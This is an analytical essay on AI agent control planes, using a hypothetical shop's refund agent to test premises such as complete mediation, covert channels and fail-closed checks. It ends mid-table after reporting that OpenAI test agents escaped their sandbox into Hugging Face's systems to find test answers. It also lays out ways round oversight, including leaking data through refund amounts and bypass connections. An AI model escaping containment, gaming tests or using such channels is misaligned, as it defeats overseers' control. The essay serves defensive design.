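# Whether a control plane can make autonomous AI agents safe

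## What a control plane for AI agents is

A control plane for AI agents is a layer of software between an agent and the systems it works on. It identifies each agent, decides which of the agent's actions may take effect, records those decisions, and can stop an agent partway through a task. An agent here is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through other software, over many steps, with little or no human input. Vendors commonly promise that such a layer makes agents safe to use in a business. Choreo Labs (2026), for instance, advertises its product as a "safe path" to running agents in production. This promise depends on several premises about the layer and the agent, none of which is obvious.

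A hypothetical online shop runs a customer-support agent that can read customer records, issue refunds and send email. This is an ordinary case. According to Choreo Labs, a company's risk staff start to ask whom an agent acts for and what it can access when it handles refunds and customer records.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To make an agent out of it, a developer writes a program around the model and gives the model each tool's name, purpose and parameters. The model can then output a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, such as a request for a refund with an order number and an amount. The program runs the matching code and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model continues with another tool call or an answer until the task ends or something interrupts it.

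Suppose a customer writes to the shop to say that a kettle arrived broken. The model requests the customer's record, and the program fetches it. The model then requests a 40-dollar refund on the order, and the program passes the request to the payment service and returns a confirmation. Finally, the model requests an email to the customer. A control plane operates while each request is still only a few lines of text, before any other system has acted on it.

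*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper on system design, bases its design on this split. The model, whose output is probabilistic, works out what can be done, and deterministic software around it governs what should be done. The paper takes as an axiom that every irreversible action passes through the deterministic software. In a real deployment, the operator (the person or organisation that configures, runs and supervises the agent) has to arrange this, and some of these actions may still bypass the software.

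### Where the term comes from

The term "control plane" comes from networking. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the part of a network that decides how devices should forward packets and sends those decisions to the devices. The forwarding plane, also called the data plane, then handles the packets. Engineers discussed this separation before 1998, and *What Is an AI Agent Control Plane?*, a guide from the software vendor Paperclip, cites a 1991 standard for broadband networks that already named the planes.

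Cloud companies adopted the vocabulary. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classifies launching a virtual machine as a control-plane action because it requires finding a physical host with room, allocating network interfaces and generating credentials. The running machine belongs to the data plane.

A router's control plane fills in the tables that the data plane uses to forward packets, but it does not inspect each packet. The analogy with agents is loose here, because a layer that is supposed to stop a wrong refund has to rule on that refund before the money moves. Checking each action comes instead from "zero trust" security, which does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the company network. In Tetrate's summary of the version from NIST, the US standards institute, a decision point in the control plane rules on access requests and enforcement points in the data plane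 carry out the rulings. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) presents governing agents as the next step in a progression in which security staff first guarded the network's edge, then checked each request, and should now check each step an agent takes.

Agent developers first used "control plane" to mean software that routes tasks between agents, as in the framework LlamaIndex (2024) released. This sense has little to do with permission. The term took on an administrative sense in the autumn of 2025, when GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* (2025) applied it to a set of administrators' settings, session views and audit logs. Three weeks later Microsoft (2025) launched Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents". By the time GitHub's product left preview in February 2026, most large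 software vendors wanted the same label or a similar one.

### One action, from request to record

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) follow a single action through the control plane they built at Aurite AI. Their example is a support agent that emails a summary to an outside party, so it applies to the invented shop with little change.

1. **Identity.** When the agent starts, a helper program beside it obtains a credential that expires within minutes. The platform issues the credential on the strength of facts that the agent's program cannot choose for itself, such as where it runs and under which account. No person registers the agent by hand.
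2. **Choice.** The model picks the email tool and composes the recipient, the subject and the body. Whoever wrote the policy (the rules by which the control plane allows, refuses or refers an action) could not have listed this exact email in advance.
3. **Decision.** The agent asks the control plane for permission. A policy engine compares the type of action and its attributes with the rules and answers "permit" or "deny". It takes the agent's identity from the connection itself and ignores any name the agent might give. It also consults a kill switch on every request, so an agent that the operator has just revoked stops at its next action.
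4. **Enforcement.** The answer goes back to the agent, which sends the email or does not. If the rules do not define this type of action at all, the control plane refuses it and notes the type and the names of its parameters, without their values. The operator can then see what agents are attempting and decide whether to define it.
5. **Record.** The control plane writes the decision to a ledger. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, that ties it to earlier entries, and a signature made with a key specific to that customer. The customer can export the entries and check them with an independent program, leaving the vendor's systems out of it.

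The answer in step 4 returns to the agent's side, so a refusal works only if the software there obeys it or has no other route to the mail server. The ledger in step 5 records a decision to permit an email, which doesn't show that the email arrived. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed reference design, makes it a rule that the control plane authorises work but must never assert that the work happened. The running system has to supply its own evidence of that.

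Behind the trace stands a division of the job into five functions, each of which answers a question:

- Discovery: does this agent exist, and does the operator know about it?
- Identity: what is it, provably?
- Governance: may it do this, decided before it does?
- Attestation: what happened, in a form that someone else can check?
- Supply chain: what is the agent made of, and has that changed?

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that all five are necessary because each covers a failure that the other four cannot. For example, if an agent never presents itself, the identity check cannot authenticate it and the policy engine cannot refuse its requests. An agent with a tampered component is a worse case, because it authenticates correctly, requests only permitted actions, and leaves an accurate record of a compromised program behaving legitimately.

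That argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the five functions are enough, and Oswal and Cadeddu don't claim that they are. They also don't offer measured results. They say in the abstract that four functions are built and running in private pilots, but their status table also lists discovery as partial, because the code for finding unknown agents exists but nothing runs it. The supply-chain check is in a separate tool outside the path of the action.

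They acknowledge that a control plane slows agents down, because each action waits for a network round trip, a policy evaluation and a write to storage. Each agent also needs its own helper program. The control plane fails closed, meaning that it refuses actions when the check is unreachable, so an outage of the control plane stops every agent under it. For an agent with a small, fixed set of actions, no outside parties and nobody who will later need proof of what it did, they recommend simpler checks inside the agent's own program. The shop's agent has only three tools, but it moves money and writes to strangers, so this exception doesn't cover it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the control plane is the most valuable target in the system, because whoever takes it over controls what every agent is allowed to do.

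Much of what these functions do serves two aims, narrowing trust and forcing evidence. Narrowing trust means that while the shop's agent handles the kettle complaint, it can read only that customer's record, refund only that order and message only that customer. These permissions end when the complaint closes. Forcing evidence means that the refund does not go through, or the complaint does not count as settled, until there is a record or test that someone else can check, such as the payment service's own entry.

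### Why older controls fit agents badly

Companies already control who does what in their systems. They built these controls for staff, who join, change jobs and leave, and for services, which are programs that engineers set up once and run for months. Oswal and Cadeddu find that an agent differs from both in three ways.

An AI agent may exist for only one task. If a control requires a person to register the agent first, it will either delay the work or, more likely, lead people to run the agent outside the control. A common shortcut is to give the agent an employee's credentials, but then nobody can distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's in the logs.

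An agent also chooses its own actions. An engineer can read a service's code and list every call it will make, but an agent's model selects each call and fills in the details at run time, and the details are usually what matters. A network rule that lets the shop's agent reach the payment service doesn't limit which refunds the agent may issue or how large they can be.

Finally, anyone who can call a programming interface can create an agent without telling the people responsible for it, so a control plane that governs only registered agents covers only those whose creators follow the rules. Microsoft advised customers to manage agents "the way you manage people", with a registry and an identity for each. But it also promised that its registry would soon list "shadow agents", the ones nobody declared, which implies that enrolment alone will miss some.

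Tallam argues that policy engines, the programs that evaluate access rules, fit agents poorly because they typically judge one request from one caller, with no memory of earlier requests. An agent may act for another agent that acts for a person, and two steps that are harmless on their own, such as reading a confidential record and sending an email, may be harmful in sequence. Oswal and Cadeddu still build on an existing identity system for services and an existing policy language, and Tallam would keep such a language for the part of the decision it handles well. Together, the papers suggest that agents need an extra layer on top of existing tools rather than a replacement for them.

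### What a control plane is not

Suppose the shop's agent goes wrong and requests a 4,000-dollar refund for the 40-dollar kettle. Several other safeguards might apply to this request, and people often confuse them with a control plane.

The shop may have used the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start, to tell it never to refund more than the price paid. The model reads this instruction along with everything else, including the customer's message, and will probably comply, but the instruction can't stop the refund if it doesn't. Training makes the model less likely to request such a refund, but it can't block a request once the model has made it. A control plane leaves the model unchanged and checks the requested amount against a limit. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a strict version of this design, in which every governing component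 is ordinary code rather than a prompt and the model stays unmodified. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly well-behaved model needs limits on its authority, because good behaviour is a property of the model while authority is a property of the deployment.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses running code can reach. It would keep the shop's agent out of the payroll files. But the refund goes through a connection the agent needs for its job, and a sandbox that controls only connections cannot distinguish a refund of 40 dollars from one of 4,000. Some products combine a sandbox with a control plane. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* (2026) describes a signed credential that states what an agent may do. Agents consult it at run time in environments such as OpenShell, a separate secure runtime from the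 chip company NVIDIA.

Orchestration frameworks coordinate which agent takes which step, in what order, and with what information. *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, by the market-research firm Forrester, treats building, orchestrating and governing agents as three separate problems. It holds that oversight must sit outside the agent's execution loop so that it still works when the agent misbehaves. This is sound if it means that the agent should not run its own check. But a monitor that only watches from outside would detect the 4,000-dollar refund after the money had gone. To prevent the refund, the check has to run separately from the agent and be able to block the refund before it is issued.

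### One name, several products

Vendors do not follow any of these boundaries. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* includes deploying agents, routing requests and coordinating work between agents, so its definition covers orchestration. Smith (2025) reported in *With Agent 365 and Security Tools, Microsoft Equips Customers* that Microsoft used the name for two products at a single conference: Agent 365, for managing a company's agents, and Foundry Control Plane, for managing their development.

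Paperclip distinguishes five kinds of product sold as control planes by what they govern: the steps of a workflow, the servers and gateways that agents run on, individual actions, the identities of agents, or units of work. Its own product governs units of work. It assigns tasks to agents, holds them to budgets and can require a review before a task counts as finished, but the company says it does not intercept every tool call. Even with this control plane working as intended, the shop could lose its 4,000 dollars and not find out until the review.

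## What it would take for a control plane to make an agent safe

The $4,000 refund is bad for the shop, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it makes the agent unsafe. The shop may be able to absorb the loss, and nobody was physically hurt. A claim that a control plane makes an agent safe means little until someone says which harms count and how much of them is acceptable.

### Safety, and what people mistake for it

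The international standards guide *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014) defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a risk is tolerable if people accept it in a particular context, given society's current values. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which no product can be. It therefore advises replacing the word with a description of the objective, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Following this advice, Choreo Labs would replace the phrase "safe path" with a list of what its product prevents.

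ISO/IEC counts only injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment as harm, so it's unclear whether emailing a customer's record to a stranger would qualify. *Safety-III*, a paper by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson on healthcare and other complex systems, defines safety more broadly as freedom from unacceptable losses, and leaves the system's stakeholders to identify those losses. This definition fits the shop better if its customers count as stakeholders, because the shop alone might list stolen money as a loss and leave out leaked addresses.

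An agent can have other properties that sound like safety, such as reliability, security, compliance or alignment, and still do harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Compliance means following the rules, and alignment means that the model aims at what its developer and operator intend.

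| Property | What it requires | How the shop's agent could have it and still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Nobody reads, changes or blocks anything without authority | With no intruder anywhere, the agent misreads an order number and cancels the wrong order |
| Reliability | The agent does what its specification requires, every time | The specification tells it to close complaints after a week of silence, and it closes one about an electrical fault |
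| Compliance | Every action keeps to the rules | It tells a customer to keep a dangerous kettle, which no rule forbids |
| Alignment | The model aims at what people intend | It trusts a price list with a misplaced decimal point and refunds 4,000 dollars |

An agent can comply with its rules and still contribute to harm. Suppose the kettle arrived with a cracked base. The agent refunds 40 dollars and tells the customer to keep the kettle, because return postage would cost more than it is worth. The amount, the order and the recipient are all within the rules. The customer then uses the kettle and gets an electric shock.

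Suppose the shop charged a customer 80 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle that never arrived, and its rules cap refunds at the item's listed price. Refunding 80 dollars would break the rule but harm nobody, since the shop owes the money. A control plane that enforces the cap would refuse this refund, yet it would permit the email about the cracked kettle. Counting rule violations to measure harm would therefore misclassify both actions.

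Human operators face the same problem. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that operators have prevented accidents by ignoring prescribed procedures, and that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident happened because operators followed the procedures they were given. They call rule-breaking that prevents an accident "unreliable but safe".

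### Why safety belongs to the whole system

In the kettle case, every component worked. The agent settled the complaint, the policy engine applied its rules correctly, and the mail server delivered the message. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar failure in the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars. Its landing legs generated spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signals as evidence that the craft had landed, which is what its engineers had understood such signals to mean, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software each performed correctly, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

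"Safety is a system property, not a component property," Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). An engineer can tell whether a valve is reliable by examining it, but not whether the plant is safe. A control plane is also a component. Its vendor can show that it applies rules correctly, but the safety of the shop's agent also depends on which tools the agent has, who wrote the rules, who reads the alerts and what the shop sells. The same product and rules might be adequate for a shop that sells scarves but not for one that sells kettles.

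Adding a control also changes the system, sometimes for the worse. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow used cases like this to argue that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in unexpected ways. Dulac and colleagues consider that too pessimistic, because designers can also remove hazards or simplify the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, follows Leveson in holding that an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model. If they add it without doing so, it gradually stops matching the real system. For the shop, this means deriving its rules from the losses it wants to prevent, rather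 than starting from the rules the product supports.

Leveson's method for analysing hazards comes from other industries, and researchers have only recently applied it to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses it because AI systems combine input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident procedures, which may interact in ways that a study of each one alone would miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that the method identified hazards in a very simple control system, but does not compare it with alternatives. *Unsafe at any AUC* leaves open whether the method will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere, but the argument about the valve doesn't depend on that.

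### Guarantees and reductions in risk

A promise about the shop's agent could take three forms, which are easy to confuse in a sales presentation:

- **An unconditional guarantee:** "The agent cannot harm a customer."
- **A conditional guarantee:** "The agent cannot issue a refund above 40 dollars, so long as every refund passes through the check and nobody has changed the limit."
- **A reduction in risk:** "With the control plane, the agent makes three wrong refunds in every thousand instead of twelve."

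No control plane can support the unconditional guarantee. ISO/IEC holds that some risk remains in every product and system even after all protective measures are in place. It also ranks guards and protective devices below design changes, because experience shows that even good guards can fail and that people get around them. A control plane is a guard in this sense, whereas taking the refund tool away from the agent would be a design change.

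A conditional guarantee can be very strong, but it holds only when its conditions are met, and it rules out a specific event rather than harm in general. Tallam, for instance, proposes an architecture in which the authority of any agent, even a compromised one, is "bounded by construction". This assumes that attackers cannot forge signatures without the keys or alter sealed records undetected, and that the decision-making component is sound. Tallam states these assumptions and says that the argument for the design's properties is not a formal proof.

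Reducing a risk is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the next case will be safe. Leveson gives the example of hospital tubes that deliver medication, oxygen and nutrition. Connectors that don't fit each other prevent staff from joining the wrong tubes, while policies and training only make the mistake rarer. Showing that a risk has fallen also requires a rate, such as wrong refunds per thousand, measured over comparable work. A year without an accident is weaker evidence than it seems. Leveson argues that people tend to believe risk has fallen when no loss occurs, although it may not have changed, and the resulting overconfidence can increase it.

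### Five premises

To get from "the shop has a control plane" to "the shop's agent is safe", an argument has to run roughly like this:

1. Every consequential action passes through a check that is intact.
2. The rules can separate harmful actions from harmless ones.
3. What stays permitted can do only tolerable harm before the agent is stopped.
4. Records and tests show truly how the agent behaves.
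5. People decide well on the cases that the control plane refers to them.

If all five conditions hold, a check either detects the agent's harmful actions or passes them to a person with good judgement. Any harm that still gets through is small, and the operator has sound evidence for all of this. If one condition fails, the agent may still do no harm, but the argument is no longer a reason to expect that.

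Suppose only the premise about the check fails, because the agent has a second connection to the payment service that nobody remembered. The 40-dollar limit is correct, but it has no effect on refunds that go through that connection. If the check is intact but the rules restrict only amounts and recipients, the email about the cracked kettle goes out.

The limit on permitted harm depends on how many actions the agent takes. The shop can bear an undeserved 40-dollar refund now and then, but 3,000 of them issued overnight, each within the cap, would cost 120,000 dollars before the staff arrive.

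False records do damage indirectly, because an operator who relies on them doesn't know whether the other premises hold and has no reason to stop an agent that is going wrong. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that while they were building their own control plane, a verifier, the component meant to check the records, checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The last premise fails if the control plane correctly refers the 4,000-dollar refund to an employee who has approved two hundred good requests that afternoon and wrongly approves this one too.

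When designing the control plane, the shop can make up for weak rules with a stricter limit on permitted harm, or for a looser limit with better rules. If the rules perfectly separated harmful actions from harmless ones, the limit would be unnecessary, and if the limit were low enough, crude rules would be good enough. But rules for an open-ended agent are never perfect, and a limit that low would usually leave the agent with little to do, so the shop usually needs both.

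The argument is demanding because all five premises must hold. If an operator is 90 percent confident in each premise and the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. Independence is doubtful in practice. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight because mechanics had left the same seals off each engine. In a small team, one person may write the rules, read the records and approve the referrals, so a single misunderstanding could undermine three premises at once.

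The argument also does not cover harm caused when the control plane refuses an action. If a limit on bulk email stops the agent from warning 500 customers that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle, the limit puts people in danger. ISO/IEC tells standards writers to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one, and a control plane needs the same care.

### Control and oversight

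The premises mix control and oversight, which *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues people should keep apart. The paper uses "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" is either policy and governance or takes place after the fact, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them, or gives people an incentive to avoid the next one. The check on a refund and the kill switch are control. The signed ledger is oversight, and its entries can't stop the refunds they record. Oversight meant to prevent failures always needs a control to act through, since an alarm is no use if nobody can intervene.

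Control needs either limits that someone has defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time. It is enough without a person only if the designers have formalised every relevant system and scenario, as they do for the pump that injects fuel into an engine. Manheim and Homewood think it becomes impossible to design controls that limit failures if the context changes or the scope of action is unconstrained. Unlike the text of an email, a refund is a little like the fuel pump, because it has an amount, an order and a limit.

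Oversight requires that someone can detect a failure and, if the aim is to correct it, that someone can undo it. Banks sometimes catch a fraud in time to reverse the payment. The shop may recover a mistaken refund, but it can't take back advice that a customer has already followed.

Manheim and Homewood conclude that supervision, their word for control and oversight together, may not be enough for a given risk. They say the developer or deployer must show that the chosen methods are sufficient, and that merely stating there is a human in the loop does not show this. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems but advise caution about many of the proposed autonomous ones.

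### Whether the model still matters

A working 40-dollar limit stops the 4,000-dollar refund whether the model made a mistake, obeyed a fraudster or departed from its task for some other reason, and the shop does not need to find out which. If a control plane can limit an agent this way, it may seem not to matter what the model is like. Oswal and Cadeddu come close to this view when they call governing agents a runtime problem and not a model-alignment problem.

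Tallam applies the same reasoning to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in material it reads as an instruction. If the injected instruction requires authority the agent lacks, the control plane blocks the action, however persuasive the text is. Tallam also cites CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from influencing which steps a program takes. CaMeL provably blocks a class of these attacks without relying on the model to behave well. The drop in completed tasks was modest, from 84 percent without the protection to 77 percent with it on a standard benchmark.

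But "enough" here applies only to what an agent may do. Tallam's architecture explicitly leaves out whether a summary the agent writes is accurate. The advice about the cracked kettle is also outside its scope. No limit on authority would have stopped it, because the agent was allowed to email that customer. Only a model that identified the danger would have given different advice.

The best argument that a sound model is indispensable is that the more open-ended the task, the more the outcome depends on choices that no rule covers, and the model makes those choices. Manheim and Homewood's account of what control requires supports this argument, although they don't conclude that a better model would solve the problem. They count training a model to avoid bad outputs as another form of control, which can fail like any other.

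A sound model is not sufficient either. Even a perfectly aligned agent would have refunded 4,000 dollars, because the misplaced decimal point gave it wrong information. It could also become what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. An impostor can do the same to an honest employee, and employers limit what even honest employees may sign for. Both cases support Oswal and Cadeddu's point that even a well-behaved model needs limits on its authority.

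Tallam therefore calls defences within the model necessary but insufficient, which is right for the shop's agent as it stands. But the shop can partly choose how much safety depends on the model. If it let the agent send only messages that staff had written and checked, including one telling customers to stop using damaged electrical goods, the model could no longer invent bad advice, though it could still pick the wrong message. The agent would also be much less useful to customers whose problems didn't fit any of the messages.

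## Whether every action passes through the check

A 40-dollar limit or a list of approved messages restricts the shop's agent only if every refund and email reaches the control plane before it takes effect. The first of the five premises is that they all do, and that the check is intact when they arrive. Engineers worked out most of the requirements in the 1970s, when they were worried about human users of shared computers.

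### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The usual defence was to keep outsiders away from the computer, but that does not stop a user with a legitimate account from writing a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, concluded that the defence had to be built into the part of the system that runs users' programs. Even an AI agent with nothing wrong with it is in that user's position, because it already has an account and chooses what to request.

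The design that Anderson recommended is the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a table of permissions. Each row of the table stands for a requester and each column for something it might use. In the shop's table, the support agent's row would have "read" under customer records, "refund up to 40 dollars" under the payment service, and nothing under payroll. The hardware and software that make the comparison have to meet three conditions:

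1. The system always invokes them.
2. Nobody can tamper with them.
3. They are small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the third condition, a mechanism might work perfectly, but nobody could know that it did. Anderson did not think that hiring people to attack the system could solve this problem. Attackers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, we still don't know whether the system is secure.

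A commercial Honeywell system of the time failed all three conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted that restriction while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Even if the operating system counts as the check during that work, it was too large to analyse completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

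Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the first condition complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If the shop's control plane relies on a stored refund permission for an hour before checking again, the agent can keep issuing refunds for up to an hour after the operator withdraws the permission. Tallam extends the principle to agents by placing checks at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the record.

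Let E be the set of actions that take effect, C the set that the check examines, and P the set that the policy permits. If the system always invokes the check, every action in E is also in C. If the check is correct and nobody has tampered with it, it lets through only actions in P. When all these conditions hold, the policy permits every action that takes effect (E ⊆ P).

This is a strong conditional guarantee, but P may still contain harmful actions, such as the email about the cracked kettle. Anderson also assumed that the system always identifies every user correctly, that the machines are physically secure, that nobody can interfere with communications and that the hardware works. For agents, we must also assume that the action carried out is the one the check examined. If the agent's own program holds the key to the payment service, a faulty program could get permission for 40 dollars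 and then request 4,000.

Some programs also tend to be exempt from the check. Anderson's rule was that any program for which the check is suspended becomes part of the security apparatus, and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. A control plane runs its own maintenance jobs, and Oswal and Cadeddu believe that in most products these jobs have broad privileges and bypass the check. The maintenance jobs in their own control plane go through the same check as customers' agents. They add that this doesn't show the check is correct, since applying a flawed check to their own jobs wouldn't fix it.

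### Routes nobody listed

The shop knows that its agent can send email and issue refunds, so it can put a check on both. But information can also leave by routes that nobody thought of as channels. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Restricting the program this way is the confinement problem. A leak generally leaves the customer with no sign that it happened, unlike a wrong answer, which is itself evidence of a fault.

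Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places where the program can write something that another program later reads. Legitimate channels, such as the bill that the program's owner sends the customer, have a proper purpose, but the amount on the bill can also encode data. Covert channels were not meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary its load on the computer, and another program can read the message from the resulting changes in speed. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing faults will not remove it.

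The shop's refunds are a legitimate channel, much like the bill. A refund of up to 40 dollars can be any of 4,000 amounts in cents, so the choice of amount can carry about 12 bits (log₂ 4,000 ≈ 12). A hundred refunds to an accomplice, each within the limit, could carry about 1,200 bits, or 150 characters, which is enough for a customer's name and address.

Lampson's remedy for such channels was to let the caller, rather than the confined program, determine what goes into them. If the payment program took the amount from the order, the agent could choose only whether to issue a refund. For the general case, Lampson gave two rules. The first, total isolation, is that a confined program may not call any other program. This is enough to prevent leaks, but it is useless for an agent, whose job is to call other programs. The second, more practical rule is that any program a confined program calls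 must be either trustworthy or confined as well.

A program that deserves such trust has to block every possible channel, and its designers can't block a channel they haven't listed. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He was still fairly hopeful, because the number of channels is finite and designers can limit how much information the remaining ones carry. In a 1975 reply, Steven Lipner was less hopeful about covert channels. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he found that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably.

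So the shop can reasonably aim for "no email leaves without a check", but "no customer data leaves" is a much larger claim, and a control plane that examines tool calls can't support it. In practice, slow and exotic channels, such as messages encoded in cents, probably matter less to a shop than ordinary ones, because an agent that can write to strangers has little need for them.

### Inside the agent's program or outside it

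The easiest place to put the check is inside the agent's own program, as a few lines of code between the model's output and the tools. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the most common arrangement and structurally the weakest. A crash or a tampered component can disable the agent's code and the check together. The same team also maintains both and releases them together, under the same deadlines. If the refund limit gets in the way of a demonstration, a developer at the shop can remove it without asking anyone.

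A check of this kind covers only the tool calls that pass through it. If a tool runs code, the check covers the request to run a script, but not the connections the script then opens. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges this limit in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a free library that checks tool calls. It classifies the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not isolation by the operating system or the hardware, and recommends containers and network policies beneath it to catch escape attempts.

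An external check runs as a separate program with its own administrators. It can hold the key to the payment service so that the agent never has it, and any refund that skips the check then fails. If the check sends the refund itself instead of returning a "yes" to the agent, it also prevents the earlier problem of a program that asks for 40 dollars and sends 4,000. To trust this arrangement, the shop has to establish that the payment service accepts no other key, which is much less work than reading every line of the agent's code.

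But an external check also misses any action that doesn't pass through it. The agent might find an employee's password in a file it can read, or place an order on a supplier's public website that requires no key. The number of such routes depends mostly on what else the agent can do. Anderson's panel thought that even the computers of 1972 could support a secure system for answering queries, so long as users could only submit queries and the system's builders were trustworthy. The panel found no existing system that anyone could certify once users could write and run their own programs. The shop's agent, with its three tools, is close to the query system. The first premise is harder to defend for an agent that writes software and has a command line, because it can also write and run its own programs.

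### Agents that never ask

Suppose a marketing employee at the shop uses her own password to connect a language model to the order database for help with a newsletter. This agent's actions never pass through the control plane. Anderson's assumption about identification also fails, because the database identifies the agent as the employee.

Oswal and Cadeddu suggest looking for such agents by comparing several imperfect sources, including code that creates agents, deployments that run them and credentials the company has issued. Mismatches between these sources are the useful results. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no known code is a serious concern, while code for an agent that nobody deployed is harmless. The comparison might still miss the newsletter agent, which could run on a laptop with a credential that the company properly issued to a person.

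The shop could instead configure the database to refuse bulk reads that don't come through the control plane. It would then matter less whether anyone found the newsletter agent. But staff need some direct access to do their work, and any agents they start can use that access too.

### A check that is switched on and checks nothing

The mechanism can also be in the right place but block nothing. As of May 2026, Microsoft was warning that if a developer adds its toolkit to an agent but forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action while the dashboard shows the status "governed". A permissive mode has the same effect if the developer doesn't realise what it permits. Microsoft credits the finding to an outside security firm, Periculo, and recommends a strict mode that refuses anything the rules don't explicitly allow. It was also working on a start-up warning and a dashboard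 that would show whether rules were in force.

Saltzer and Schroeder had explained why allowing whatever nobody has forbidden is a dangerous default. A mistake in such a system usually lets through something that should have been refused, and in normal use nobody may notice. When a system instead refuses whatever nobody has permitted, a mistake usually causes a refusal, and someone soon complains. The shop's staff would hear within the hour about an agent that can't issue refunds, but they would see nothing wrong with an agent that has no refund limit until it issued its first large refund.

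The verifier that Oswal and Cadeddu found idle after fifty days is a related case, although its failure left records unexamined rather than letting actions through unchecked. They found the same pattern elsewhere in their system, including a catalogue of alerts that nothing evaluated and a readiness test that could never give a negative result. Each component reported itself healthy because no errors had arrived, but a disconnected component produces none.

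The shop could get positive evidence that the check is working by having a test account request a forbidden refund every few minutes. It would raise an alarm if the request succeeded or if no refusal came back. This would reveal an empty policy file within minutes, but it would test only the route that the test account uses, so it would miss a forgotten second connection.

### Refusing when the check is down

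When the check is broken or unreachable, a control plane can fail closed and refuse every action, or fail open and let actions proceed unchecked. A product can fail closed without refusing actions that no rule mentions, or the reverse. Microsoft's toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating the rules, but allows every action when there are no rules.

Oswal and Cadeddu argue for failing closed because a check that fails open protects the operator only when nothing is wrong. Another reason is that anyone who can overload a fail-open check can switch it off. An agent could do this even without an attacker. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a person who meets a refusal reads the error and stops, whereas an agent in a loop may keep retrying. They therefore store refused unknown actions as one row per type, so that an agent can't fill the table.

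The main drawback is more outages, because the agent can't work when the control plane is down. If the shop's agent and its control plane are each available 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, the agent can work only 99.8 percent of the time, and its downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. A shop can tolerate this because staff can handle complaints by hand for an afternoon. But one control plane may serve many agents, and it has to be dependable enough for the most critical of them.

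Delay is a smaller problem for most agents. A customer waiting for a refund, for example, won't notice it. Microsoft reports that evaluating the rules takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and that a governed exchange between agents on different machines takes 5 to 50 milliseconds in total, mostly for cryptography and the network. Tallam measured decision times under 10 microseconds, but only for the core of the policy engine.

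The record-keeping is harder to speed up. If the control plane signs each entry in its chained ledger before it answers, requests queue behind one another. It can instead answer as soon as it has safely stored the decision and sign a little later, but until it signs, someone could alter the entry undetected. Oswal and Cadeddu rightly treat this choice as a matter of security as well as performance.

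### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could exploit software flaws, and the agents were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe a boundary of sandboxes and network controls that engineers had tested and validated. This was not a control plane of the kind vendors sell, but it also depended on every action passing through the check.

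| What OpenAI relied on | What remained open | What followed |
|---|---|---|
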